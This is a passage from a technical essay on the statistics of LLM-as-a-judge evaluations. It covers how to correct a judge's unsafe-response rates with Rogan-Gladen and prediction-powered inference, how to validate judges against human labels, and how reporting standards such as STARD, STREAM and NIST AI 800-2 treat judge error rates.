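The Rogan-Gladen margin is 5.9 here, not 5.3, because this comparison uses only the 600 unlabelled verdicts. The tuned version, often called PPI++, uses the λ that minimizes the variance. With a poor judge, that λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. The Rogan-Gladen estimator instead gives the verdicts more weight as the judge gets worse.

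*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples even plain PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than guessing. The paper also compares the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, with 41 to 49 labelled comparisons per pair of models. The 90% intervals averaged 76 to 96 percentage points wide for Rogan-Gladen and 27 to 30 for tuned PPI. The judges were weak, with *J* between 0.14 and 0.46. The human labels alone would have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, so adding the judges' verdicts did not narrow the intervals, even with tuned PPI.

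PPI does worse when the labelled responses come from a different source. Suppose the team reuses its 300 labels for a chatbot whose true unsafe rate is 50%, and the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge would flag 44% of its responses. Plain PPI subtracts the old net error of 1.7 points and gives 42%, while Rogan-Gladen recovers the correct 50%. Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan-Gladen for this reason, and their simulations show the same pattern. Chen and colleagues leave such shifts to future work.

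The two positions are compatible because they concern different situations. Fiedler also shows that PPI doesn't solve the problem of borrowed labels. Its estimate for a new chatbot is unbiased only if λ is 1/*J*, which makes it the Rogan-Gladen estimator and therefore just as sensitive to changes in the error rates.

On MMLU-Pro, tuned PPI with labels from both models did best overall. Using the same total number of labels as the shared correction, it gave a maths difference within about one point of zero. In biology, its estimate favoured the right model but gave a lead of 14 or 15 points instead of 4.8, and doubling the labels barely helped. With such weak judges, the estimate depended almost entirely on which questions happened to be in the labelled third.

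### How many labels a judge can save

A better formula can't extract more information than the verdicts contain. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025), the researchers prove that for yes-or-no scores, no unbiased method that uses only the labels and verdicts can beat tuned PPI. Even with unlimited verdicts, it multiplies the value of the human labels by at most

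1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is again the correlation between verdicts and labels. With the running example's ρ² of 0.54, the 300 labels can never do the work of more than about 650.

Their main result concerns new models that may be better than the judge. If the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed. Kim's planning example, which reduced the number of labels needed from 200 to 65, requires a ρ² of 0.70, which is impossible in this situation.

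Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark, and on MT-Bench. The gain stayed below a factor of two except when strong judges graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MMLU, it was often far below two.

For a safety test, success means a safe response, so the limit applies whenever the chatbot is safe more often than the judge is right. Very safe chatbots easily meet this condition. If the running example's judge graded a chatbot with a true unsafe rate of 1%, most of the judge's flags would be false alarms and ρ² would fall to about 0.09. Even unlimited judge verdicts would then help only as much as about 10% more human labels.

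A judge can exceed the limit when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, for example because the judge has a reference solution. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the gain in the MMLU experiments, but it remained below a factor of two when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge. The limit applies only to estimating an overall rate, so a judge that finds 45 of 55 unsafe responses can still save reviewers a lot of reading.

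### Which figure to publish

A team with a random sample of human labels from the chatbot it is testing should publish both the raw and corrected rates, and lead with the corrected one because it estimates what most readers want to know. Publishing the raw rate with its counts lets readers apply a different correction later. Tuned PPI is the better correction method in this case. For the running example, it gives 18.3% plus or minus 3.5 points for the scored responses, compared with a raw rate of 20% (180 out of 900).

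If the labelled responses came from another chatbot, the headline should still give the raw rate, described as the share of responses that the judge flagged. A Rogan-Gladen estimate can appear beside it, along with the assumption that the judge has the same error rates on both chatbots. A team that wants to claim one chatbot is safer than another should label responses from both, especially if their rates are close.

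The team should report the raw rate without correcting it when there are no human labels, or when one of the judge's error rates is estimated from only a handful of them. The raw rate then supports no claim about the true rate, not even a bound. If the judge is so weak that tuning sets λ near zero, the team should report the rate from the human labels and leave the judge's verdicts out of the estimate.

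## When measured error rates justify trusting a judge

Many teams never correct a judge's verdicts. They compare the judge with people once, find that it does well, and from then on treat its verdicts as if people had given them. The argument for doing this runs as follows:

1. The judge agreed with people on a validation set.
2. The new responses resemble the ones in that set.
3. The judge's remaining errors are small enough for the decision at hand.
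4. So the team can rely on the judge's verdicts.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but a published agreement figure is evidence only for the first of them.

### Agreement with people

The case for trusting a judge is strongest on tasks where people disagree with each other. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that on subjective tasks, well-prompted judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other. The judge in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable chatbot behaviour, came close to that level. On 90 responses, its kappa with individual annotators was 0.71, compared with 0.76 between annotators. A team that would have accepted one person's labels therefore has little reason to reject this judge.

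Human agreement is a weaker benchmark for a judge when people often disagree with each other. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tests whether models hold their position when challenged, two annotators had a kappa of only 0.395 on 30 shared items. The judge's kappa on the same items was between 0.405 and 0.469. The paper attributes the low agreement more to ambiguous labels than to the judge, which is plausible. But a judge that agrees with the annotators about as well as they agree with each other could still be a poor measure of whether a model gave in.

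A judge's measured overall accuracy also depends on how many hard items the validation set contains. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges with a basic prompt were 96.6% accurate overall but 61.8% accurate on ambiguous items. By the published counts, ambiguous items made up about 8% of the verdicts but 88% of the errors. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups items by how much people agreed on them and, within each group, compares the judge with a person whose labels were held out.

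Agreement can vary just as much between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three judges with a human consensus on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The judges' overall kappas ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, but their kappas on single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. A team that cares mostly about one criterion, such as whether a reply validates a delusion, needs the judge's kappa for that criterion.

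### Whether new responses resemble the validated ones

A judge's error rates can change even if it treats every chatbot the same way. Suppose a judge catches 90% of short unsafe responses and 50% of long ones. If 80% of the unsafe responses in the validation set are short, the judge misses 18% of the unsafe responses in that set. If only 20% of another chatbot's unsafe responses are short, the judge misses 42% of that chatbot's unsafe responses.

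Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an earlier analysis in which the change was even larger. Three judges assessed whether web-browsing agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Ameur and colleagues didn't rerun that analysis and caution that length may not be the cause.

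Two audits of safety judges show how far performance can move. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with the majority vote of three people on 596 responses to harmful requests. One judge was a dedicated classifier, trained specifically for this task, and the other three were general language models with a short rubric. The last two columns below use counts implied by Gao's figures:

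| Judge | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 1% | 3% |

People called 45% of these responses harmful. Depending on the judge, a paper could have reported anywhere from 3% to 53%. High precision doesn't make a judge's rate accurate, since the judge with the highest precision missed 83% of the harmful responses. Gao recommends multiplying the judged rate by precision, but notes that this can't correct for low recall. For Qwen2.5-7B, it would lower the rate from 8.4% to 7.9%, slightly further from the human rate of 45%.

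The three general judges were small open models, and Gao didn't tune their prompts, so their recall is weak evidence of how well a current frontier model would do. The classifier had an advantage because the 596 responses are the validation set that accompanies it.

The same classifier did far worse in the other audit. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (ICML, 2026), Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues collected 6,642 human labels on responses from four open-weight models to 100 harmful requests. They tested four judges on a subset of 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless for each combination of model and attack method. When the requests were unmodified, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% on responses from Llama-3.1-8B to 58% on those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. With equal classes, Youden's J is twice the accuracy minus 1, so J ranged from −0.10 to 0.16, compared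 with 0.81 on Gao's data.

Across all four judges, accuracy was slightly lower on responses from the smaller models. It also differed between types of content, such as misinformation and cybercrime, and varied widely between individual requests.

The name "coin flip" overstates how badly these judges would do on ordinary responses. To save labelling effort, Schwinn and colleagues had people label only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged, so every harmless response in the data was one that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged. The running example's judge flags 6% of safe responses, but if it shared half of StrongREJECT's false alarms, it would flag 50% of the safe responses in a sample like this. The annotators also counted partial compliance as harmful, even when the information was wrong, so a judge with a stricter definition of harm would lose accuracy for that reason alone.

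The classifier's fall from 0.81 to around zero could come from new models, harder cases, a different standard or all of these. The differences between evaluated models are harder to dismiss, because all four went through the same filter. The paper also leaves StrongREJECT's error rate unclear. It lists 1,437 responses as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but gives the percentages as 78% and 22%, the wrong way round for those counts.

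Schwinn and colleagues propose ReliableBench, a benchmark that keeps the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate. Average accuracy on these is 70%, compared with an accuracy on all the requests that the paper's text gives as 57% and a figure caption gives as 53%. Part of that gain is probably luck, since the researchers chose the requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy. A comparison on these requests should still be more trustworthy, but it covers less. A chatbot could do well on the 41 and still give dangerous answers to the other 59, which include the requests where a judge is least likely to notice such answers.

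### Checking the new responses directly

A team can test for resemblance by labelling some of the new responses. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose doing this for every new system or time period. The team adjusts the judge's scores to match trusted labels on one system, then labels a small sample from the next and tests whether the average gap between the adjusted scores and the labels is zero. If it isn't, the team must recalibrate or make no claim about that system's level of performance. In their experiment, the adjustment worked for three variants of a system but left the scores far too high for a deliberately unhelpful one. The trusted labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment doesn't show how well the check works with human labels.

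Passing such a check is weak evidence if it uses few labels. With the running example's error counts, the average gap between verdicts and labels has a margin of about eight percentage points with 50 labels and four with 200. A judge whose net error had grown by five points would usually pass the 50-label check. Like any net error, the average gap can also stay near zero while both error rates rise.

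Matching new responses to old ones by their features takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues simulated agents whose runs fell into 48 combinations of length, type of task and tool use. They used a combination only if it had at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. With 600 labels, the usable combinations covered 21% of a new agent's runs, and the estimates were off by 19 points on average. With 4,800 labels, coverage rose to 80% and the average error fell to 8 points. Labelling a random 12% of the new agent's own runs, and combining those labels with the judge's verdicts, reduced the average error to about two points.

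### Locating a judge's bias

If a check turns up disagreement, the team needs to know where it comes from. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe a regression framework for this, developed at UK AISI. People and judges grade the same responses, and a statistical model then explains each grade by who gave it and what they were grading. For yes-or-no verdicts, it could take this form:

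log-odds of "unsafe" = baseline + grader + evaluated model + item + (grader × evaluated model) + (grader × item)

The log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The grader term measures how strict a grader is in general, and the evaluated-model term measures how often a model's responses are flagged after accounting for strictness. The combined terms show where bias occurs. Suppose people flag 20% of the responses from each of two chatbots, while the judge flags 20% from one and 30% from the other. The grader term would show that the judge is somewhat too strict, and the grader × evaluated model term would show that the extra strictness falls on one chatbot. The same term would show whether a judge favours its own model family. Researchers can add response length to test whether the judge rewards long answers.

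The framework can also separate consistent bias from noise. In one example, Dubois and colleagues found that a standard agreement statistic was below zero, which would normally suggest that the graders were unreliable. When they removed the effect of each grader's general strictness, agreement rose substantially. The graders had mostly been using the scale differently, which is much easier to correct than random error. All the data in the paper are simulated, so it demonstrates the method but doesn't show how often real judges are biased in these ways.

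Dubois and colleagues suggest judging whether a bias is negligible by setting a *region of practical equivalence*, a range of differences too small to matter. The judge is accepted as equivalent to people only if the whole interval for the grader effect lies inside this range. A common default is ±0.18 in log-odds. In the running example, the judge is stricter than people by 0.11, but the interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.3, which extends past 0.18, so 300 labels aren't enough to call them equivalent.

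The default is also arbitrary. A difference of 0.18 in log-odds is about 2.7 percentage points for a chatbot with an 18% unsafe rate, but less than 0.2 points for one with a 1% rate. Whether either difference matters depends on what the team will do with the result.

### Errors small enough for the decision

Jain and colleagues' study of feedback for students shows that the same verdicts can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 programs and also acted as judges. People labelled the feedback from six of the models. Labelling the feedback from the five that the researchers added to an existing dataset took about 200 hours. Most of the judges missed over three quarters of the invalid feedback, which made the models look better than they were. The worst single judge misstated one model's share of valid feedback by 17.6 percentage points.

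Jain and colleagues then combined the judges and rejected any piece of feedback that at least four of the fourteen called invalid. This rule estimated every model's share of valid feedback to within 2.8 points, but it caught only 31% of the invalid feedback and wrongly rejected 4.5% of the valid. Since 7.5% of all feedback was invalid, the combined judges would reject about 6.5%, which is close to the true share only because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel. If a school used them as a filter, nearly two thirds of the feedback it blocked would be valid. Adding more judges like these might not help much, because all fourteen missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback.

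The study's best method, which models each judge's error rates, used human labels for five models to predict how well a sixth performed, and was off by 1.2 points on average. This is less impressive than it looks, because assuming the sixth model did as well as the average of the other five, without using a judge, would have been off by only 2.3 points.

*Screening for rare harm* requires a low false negative rate above all. False alarms take up reviewers' time, but a team can plan for that. In Gao's audit, the classifier would suit this purpose best because it missed only 7 of 270 harmful responses, although it also flagged 16% of harmless ones.

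*Ranking two chatbots* is possible even when the judge's percentages are badly wrong, as long as its error rates are the same for both. With the classifier's error rates, chatbots whose true rates are 5% and 15% would appear to have rates of 20% and 28%. Neither figure is usable, but the order is right. A difference in false positive rates is more likely to change the order than a high rate shared by both chatbots. If the judge instead flagged 26% of the safer chatbot's safe responses, that chatbot would appear to have a rate of 30% and the order would reverse.

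*ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark of proactive assistants, claims only that its judge is good enough to compare overall pass rates, not that it can replace people. This is a sensible way to report a moderately reliable judge. But comparing models depends on the judge treating them alike, and the paper has only about four human-checked items for each combination of model and trigger, too few to measure the judge's agreement with people for each model.

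*Showing that a rate is below a limit* makes different demands again. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert a limit on the true rate into a limit on the judged rate, then lower it to allow for sampling error in the verdicts and in the judge's measured error rates. The chatbot passes if the judge flags less than this. For the running example, with at most a 5% chance of passing a chatbot whose true rate is at the limit, the results are approximately:

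| Limit on the true unsafe rate | Judge must flag less than | Judge flagged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 21.3% | 20% | Pass |
| 20% | 17.8% | 20% | Fail |
| 1% | 4.0% | 20% | Fail |

The chatbot fails the 20% limit even though its corrected rate is 18.3%, because the margin of error is too wide. Passing the 1% limit is practically impossible with this judge. Even a perfectly safe chatbot would fail, because the judge would flag about 6% of its responses. Human labels alone could do better, because finding no unsafe responses among 300 would be barely enough to support a claim of under 1%. Feng and colleagues prove more generally that a judge makes this kind of test more powerful only if its quality is above a threshold that depends on the limit and the sample sizes.

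### Fixed cut-offs

Some researchers use one threshold for every purpose. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) required a judge to reach a kappa of 0.70 and a "false-positive rate" of at most 15% on each of two sets of 30 items. Two candidate judges passed. *EUDAIMONIA* cites the Landis–Koch convention, under which its kappa of 0.71 is "substantial".

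There is a reasonable case for a shared threshold. A team that sets a threshold in advance can't decide after seeing the results that its judge is good enough. A shared threshold also takes little work to apply, lets readers compare studies, and would have excluded the two Qwen judges in Gao's audit.

But kappa depends on how common the positive class is. The running example's judge has a kappa of 0.73 on a chatbot with an 18.3% unsafe rate, which passes the 0.70 threshold. With the same error rates, its kappa would be 0.52 at an unsafe rate of 5% and 0.19 at 1%, so whether the judge passes depends on which chatbot the team tests it on.

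Whether a judge passes a small validation set depends a lot on chance. With 30 items, a kappa near 0.8 has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 in either direction, and a judge whose true kappa was exactly 0.70 would pass each set about half the time. The 15% limit in the deception study applies to the share of the judge's "lie" labels that people rejected. This share is 1 minus precision, so it doesn't measure how many lies the judge missed.

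Another option is to set the threshold relative to how well people agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) counts a judge as human-like if its average kappa is within one standard deviation of the average between people, which was 0.801. This avoids requiring a kappa of 0.70 on a task where people reach only 0.395. But it can't show whether the judge's errors all point in one direction, and it would accept a judge with very low agreement on a task where agreement between people is also very low.

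A fixed cut-off therefore works best for rejecting judges. To accept one, the team should write down before validation which errors are acceptable for its decision and at what rates. It should then check that the whole confidence interval for each error rate is within the limit.

### When to validate again

*A new judge version or prompt* should be tested on the existing labelled responses, which requires no new human labels unless the team has used those responses to tune the prompt. The team should compare lenient and strict errors as well as overall accuracy, because the balance between them can shift while accuracy barely changes. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, accuracy was 96.6% with the basic prompt and 96.0% with the most detailed one, but the lenient share of errors fell from 81% to 52%. Lenient errors dropped from about 330 to 249, while strict errors tripled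 from about 76 to 226. A provider may also update a model without changing its name, so it is worth rerunning the judge on a fixed set of responses regularly, even when the team has changed nothing.

*Evaluating a new model or domain* requires new human labels, because the old ones describe different responses. New labels are particularly important if the new model is related to the judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same company, because the judge and the model make the same mistakes. Fiedler suggests that a team can share labels across a set of models in later evaluations once it has established that the judge's error rates are stable across those models.

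*A shift in coverage* is a warning sign that takes no extra work to monitor. If coverage in the running example fell from 90% to 80% on the next version of the chatbot, the judge might be refusing more dangerous content or failing on longer answers. Either way, the scored responses would differ in kind from those the team used to measure the error rates. The team should label a sample of both the scored and the unscorable responses before publishing a new figure.

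Teams that check a judge continuously need wider intervals than teams that check it once. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits and recalculated the result after every run, up to 3,000 runs per audit. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true rate every time in only 53.5% of the audits. A *confidence sequence*, a wider interval designed for repeated checks, did so in 99.5%. A team that keeps adding labels until its judge appears acceptable should use a confidence sequence or fix the number of labels before it starts.

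## What reporting standards ask for and what is disclosed

Readers can check or correct a judge-graded result only if the team publishes the counts behind it. Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on LLM judges and recorded the kind of output each judge gives and the statistics each paper reports. They classed eleven papers as mainly about graded scores, such as 1 to 5, seven as mainly about choices between two responses, and only three as mainly about yes-or-no verdicts like those in the running example.

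Researchers mostly chose statistics that suited the type of output, but rarely explained how they handled ties, invalid replies and abstentions. Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench study did better than most because it reported agreement both with and without ties. The judge prompts in the paper that introduced Ragas mention insufficient information, but the paper doesn't report it as an outcome.

The audit's table has no column for missing verdicts, so a reader can't count how many of the 24 papers left them unexplained. Fourteen of the papers date from 2023, and practice may have changed since. The table also doesn't identify any paper that presented several identical coefficients on yes-or-no data as separate evidence, the mistake Rao and Callison-Burch warn about most. The papers that report several correlations mostly do so for graded scores, where the correlations can differ.

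### An eleven-item checklist

Rao and Callison-Burch end with eleven recommendations, which fall into four groups:

| Group | What to report |
|---|---|
| Scale (2 items) | Name the type of output before any statistic. For yes-or-no verdicts, give at most one of the five identical coefficients. |
| Missing verdicts (4 items) | Say beside every figure how it treats abstentions, ties and invalid replies. Publish the rate of each. If the figure excludes them, give coverage too. If it keeps them as a third class, say how much each kind of disagreement counts. |
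| Confusion matrix (3 items) | Give kappa alongside accuracy. Publish the four counts, or at least precision and recall. For criteria with undefined statistics, give the counts and write "NA". |
| Aggregation (2 items) | Name the level at which the statistic was calculated. For a panel of judges, give one measure of agreement between them and a confusion matrix for each judge. |

The aggregation items matter because a team could publish different numbers as "the judge's kappa" depending on how it combines the criteria. In one of the paper's examples, a rubric has an easy criterion that applies to 80% of responses, with a kappa of 0.9, and a hard one that applies to 5%, with a kappa of 0.2. Pooling all the decisions gives a kappa of about 0.85, while averaging the two criteria gives 0.55.

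The checklist covers the comparison between the judge and people, but not the percentage published for the evaluated model. It also has no items on confidence intervals, how the team chose the validation set, or who labelled it. A team could follow all eleven items with a validation set of 30 hand-picked responses labelled by one annotator.

### Reporting rules in medicine

Medicine has dealt with the same problem for longer. Reviews in the 1990s found that many studies of diagnostic tests left out basic information about their methods, and that studies with weak designs tended to report higher accuracy. In 2003, researchers and journal editors published STARD, the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies, and revised it in 2015.

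The 2015 version of STARD has 30 items. One covers how the researchers handled indeterminate results from either the test or the reference standard, and another covers missing data. Others call for the intended sample size and the reason for it, a table of test results against reference results, and accuracy estimates with a measure of precision such as a 95% interval. STARD also calls for a diagram showing how many participants reached each stage. For the running example, the diagram would start with 1,000 attempted responses, split them into 900 scored and 100 unscorable, and then show the 300 that people labelled.

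Many medical journals ask authors to follow STARD, which gives it some force without making it law. Compliance has improved since 2003, but slowly.

STARD-AI, published in 2025, adds or modifies 18 items for diagnostic tests that use AI. These include where the data came from, how the AI system works and whether it performs worse for some groups of patients. STARD-AI applies to medical tests, but most of it would make sense for an LLM judge if "test" meant the judge and "reference standard" meant the human labels.

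The US Food and Drug Administration's 2007 guidance on diagnostic test studies advises against discarding inconclusive results. It recommends calculating performance twice, once with those results counted as positive and once with them counted as negative. The guidance is explicitly non-binding, but it matters because the agency reviews many tests before companies can sell them.

This would make a large difference in the running example. The judge's published error rates cover only scored responses, of which an estimated 165 are unsafe and 735 safe. The human labels on the unscorable responses suggest that another 60 unsafe and 40 safe ones are among those 100. Including them gives:

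| Unscorable responses count as | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (left out) | 18% | 6% |
| Passed by the judge | 90/225 = 40% | 45/775 = 6% |
| Flagged by the judge | 30/225 = 13% | 85/775 = 11% |

A company that filters responses with this judge and releases those the judge can't score would therefore release 40% of the unsafe responses, more than twice the share a reader would expect from the published error rate. If it held those back, it would release 13% of the unsafe responses.

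The guidance also reserves "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with an accepted reference standard. For comparisons between a new test and another imperfect test, it recommends reporting "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead. Researchers who check one LLM judge against another could adopt the same rule, since agreement between two judges does not show how often either is right.

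### Standards for AI evaluations

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for what developers should disclose about tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. A model report (also called a system card) earns one point for satisfying a criterion and half a point for partly satisfying it. The information must be in the report itself, so pointing readers to a benchmark's original paper doesn't count.

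*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside organisations that test models. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union. The document mostly covers how to run an evaluation, while STREAM covers only how to report one.

| | STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
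|---|---|---|
| Judge | Name the underlying model and any modifications, describe the grading process, and say whether anyone compared it with human or other automated graders | Validate the judge against human judgements on a representative sample, and check it for bias and calibration |
| Items without a verdict | No criterion in the summary checklist | No rule for counting or reporting them, but evaluators should keep the judge's logs |
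| Sample size | Give the number of unique items and, if they are a subset, say how the developer chose them | Use power analysis where possible to choose the number of items |
| Uncertainty | Give uncertainty measures and the number of runs | Report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals |
| Binding? | No | No |

Neither document would have required the team in the running example to disclose its 100 unscorable responses. Under STREAM, the team could satisfy the sample-size criterion by writing "1,000 items", although it calculated the 20% from 900.

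STREAM's summary checklist also asks for less about automated graders than about human ones. It asks for the level of agreement between human graders, but for a model grader it asks only whether anyone compared it with other graders. Even disclosing that nobody checked the judge is informative, and it takes one sentence. But a team that did check should have to publish the result, preferably as four counts.

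The running example is also outside the scope of both documents. STREAM's first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, though McCaslin and colleagues expect extending it to be fairly easy. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes tests of refusals and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way from its document. This gap is significant because teams now use judges to measure rates of unsafe responses.

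The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of its own practices, AI 800-2, in January 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described the practices as preliminary and voluntary and invited comments until 31 March. The draft has separate sections on choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the reporting practices in more detail. The draft distinguishes two sources of uncertainty: randomness in a model's responses and the choice of test items. It asks evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results" and lists releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. Item-level results would let readers count missing verdicts themselves, as long as evaluators leave failed items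 in the file.

The Princeton researchers want NIST to also ask for the variation between repeated runs of each task. They found that grading errors can distort some results more than others. On a customer service benchmark called τ-bench, wrong answer keys made agents look overconfident when they were confident and right. After they removed the tasks with known errors, almost every agent's measured ability to predict its own failures improved. An accuracy figure for the grader would not have revealed this, so evaluators who publish several kinds of result may need to check the grader's effect on each one.

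A second NIST report, AI 800-3, uses results from 22 language models and three benchmarks to test generalised linear mixed models, a statistical method that can account for differences between test items. In many cases, the mixed models quantified uncertainty more precisely than current methods. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, is more general. It asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test and document its metrics, datasets and protocols.

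The closest thing to a binding rule is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is law. A regulator could reasonably argue that a result from an unchecked judge lacks internal validity, meaning that flaws in the method might explain it. The three requirements are still much less specific than a list of counts to report.

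### What laboratories disclosed

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM, a reporting standard they had all helped write, to three model reports from spring 2025. Two of the researchers scored most of the evaluations independently. All three then settled disagreements and sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

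| Model report | Evaluation | Criteria at least partially met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI's o3 | Long-form Biorisk Questions | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Its best-documented evaluation | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-documented evaluation | 5 of 19 |

These totals include criteria about threats, human baselines and the interpretation of results, so they don't measure how well each company reported on its judges. STREAM's checklist also has no criterion for unscorable items, so a company could get a perfect score without disclosing how many it had excluded.

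The companies often left out details that a competitor had included. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory problems. Only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for its result, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. Of the 23 criteria, 8 were fully met by at least one evaluation in the three reports, and 16 were at least partially met. No report included an example benchmark question or a description of what evidence would overturn its conclusions.

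Small omissions could change a reader's conclusions. On the virology test, OpenAI's report gave both o3 and the older o1 a score of 59%, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's developers later used their recommended version, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's report named the easier format but didn't explain that it might hide differences between models.

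Sample size can be a problem even when a company discloses it. Anthropic's report included a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge. With so few questions, a score near 50% has a 95% Wilson interval of about 34% to 66%, before allowing for any grading errors. Reed and colleagues add that without an example question, readers can't tell whether the test requires planning or recalling facts.

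Reed and colleagues deliberately chose companies whose reports were among the most detailed, so other developers probably disclosed less. But the reports predate STREAM, and the three companies' reporting may well have improved since. OpenAI's 2026 warning about how it chose the conversations for GPT-6 Astra's tests is a good sign, though it doesn't replace reporting the judge's error rates.

### Cost and clutter

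Developers have reasons to resist longer reports. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that companies write model reports on tight commercial schedules, often with contributions from several teams. A page of counts could also distract from the one number most readers want. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has not settled which practices evaluators with few resources should prioritize.

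Rao and Callison-Burch reply that their checklist costs nothing beyond the counts that a validation already produces. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for STREAM and found that many criteria take only a few sentences. For the running example, a full disclosure could look like this:

> An estimated 18.3% of scored responses were unsafe, plus or minus 3.5 points. The judge flagged 180 of 1,000 responses as unsafe and gave no verdict on 100 (60 unreadable replies, 30 refusals and 10 abstentions). In a random sample of 300 scored responses with human labels, the judge had 45 true positives, 15 false positives, 10 false negatives and 230 true negatives.

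This takes 56 words and still starts with the headline. It contains nine counts, from which a reader can calculate the coverage, the worst-case bounds, both error rates, precision and kappa. A team with results for many models and types of harm could put the same nine counts in a spreadsheet, with one row per result.

Five of the nine counts (the responses attempted, the flags and the three kinds of failure) come from the evaluation logs. Reporting them takes little work if the team has kept the judge's logs and its software doesn't record failures as zeros. The other four require human labels, which can be expensive, as in Jain and colleagues' study of student feedback. So the reply that the counts already exist is right only for a team that has validated its judge. A team without labels can publish the first five counts and say that nobody has compared the judge's verdicts with human labels.

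A transcript from a bioweapons test could help someone build a weapon, so a company has a better reason to withhold it than to withhold the number of replies the judge couldn't read, which carries no such risk. STREAM lets a company share dangerous details privately with an independent body, which then confirms in the model report that they were shared.

Incentives seem to me a bigger obstacle to disclosure than cost. A company that admits its judge misses 18% of unsafe responses may look less careful than a competitor that publishes no error rate. Voluntary standards do little about this, because the companies with the weakest judges have the most to gain by ignoring them. Medical journals and regulators reduce the problem by asking every study for the same information. Public leaderboards could fairly easily do something similar by listing a judge-graded score only if the developer supplies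 the nine counts.
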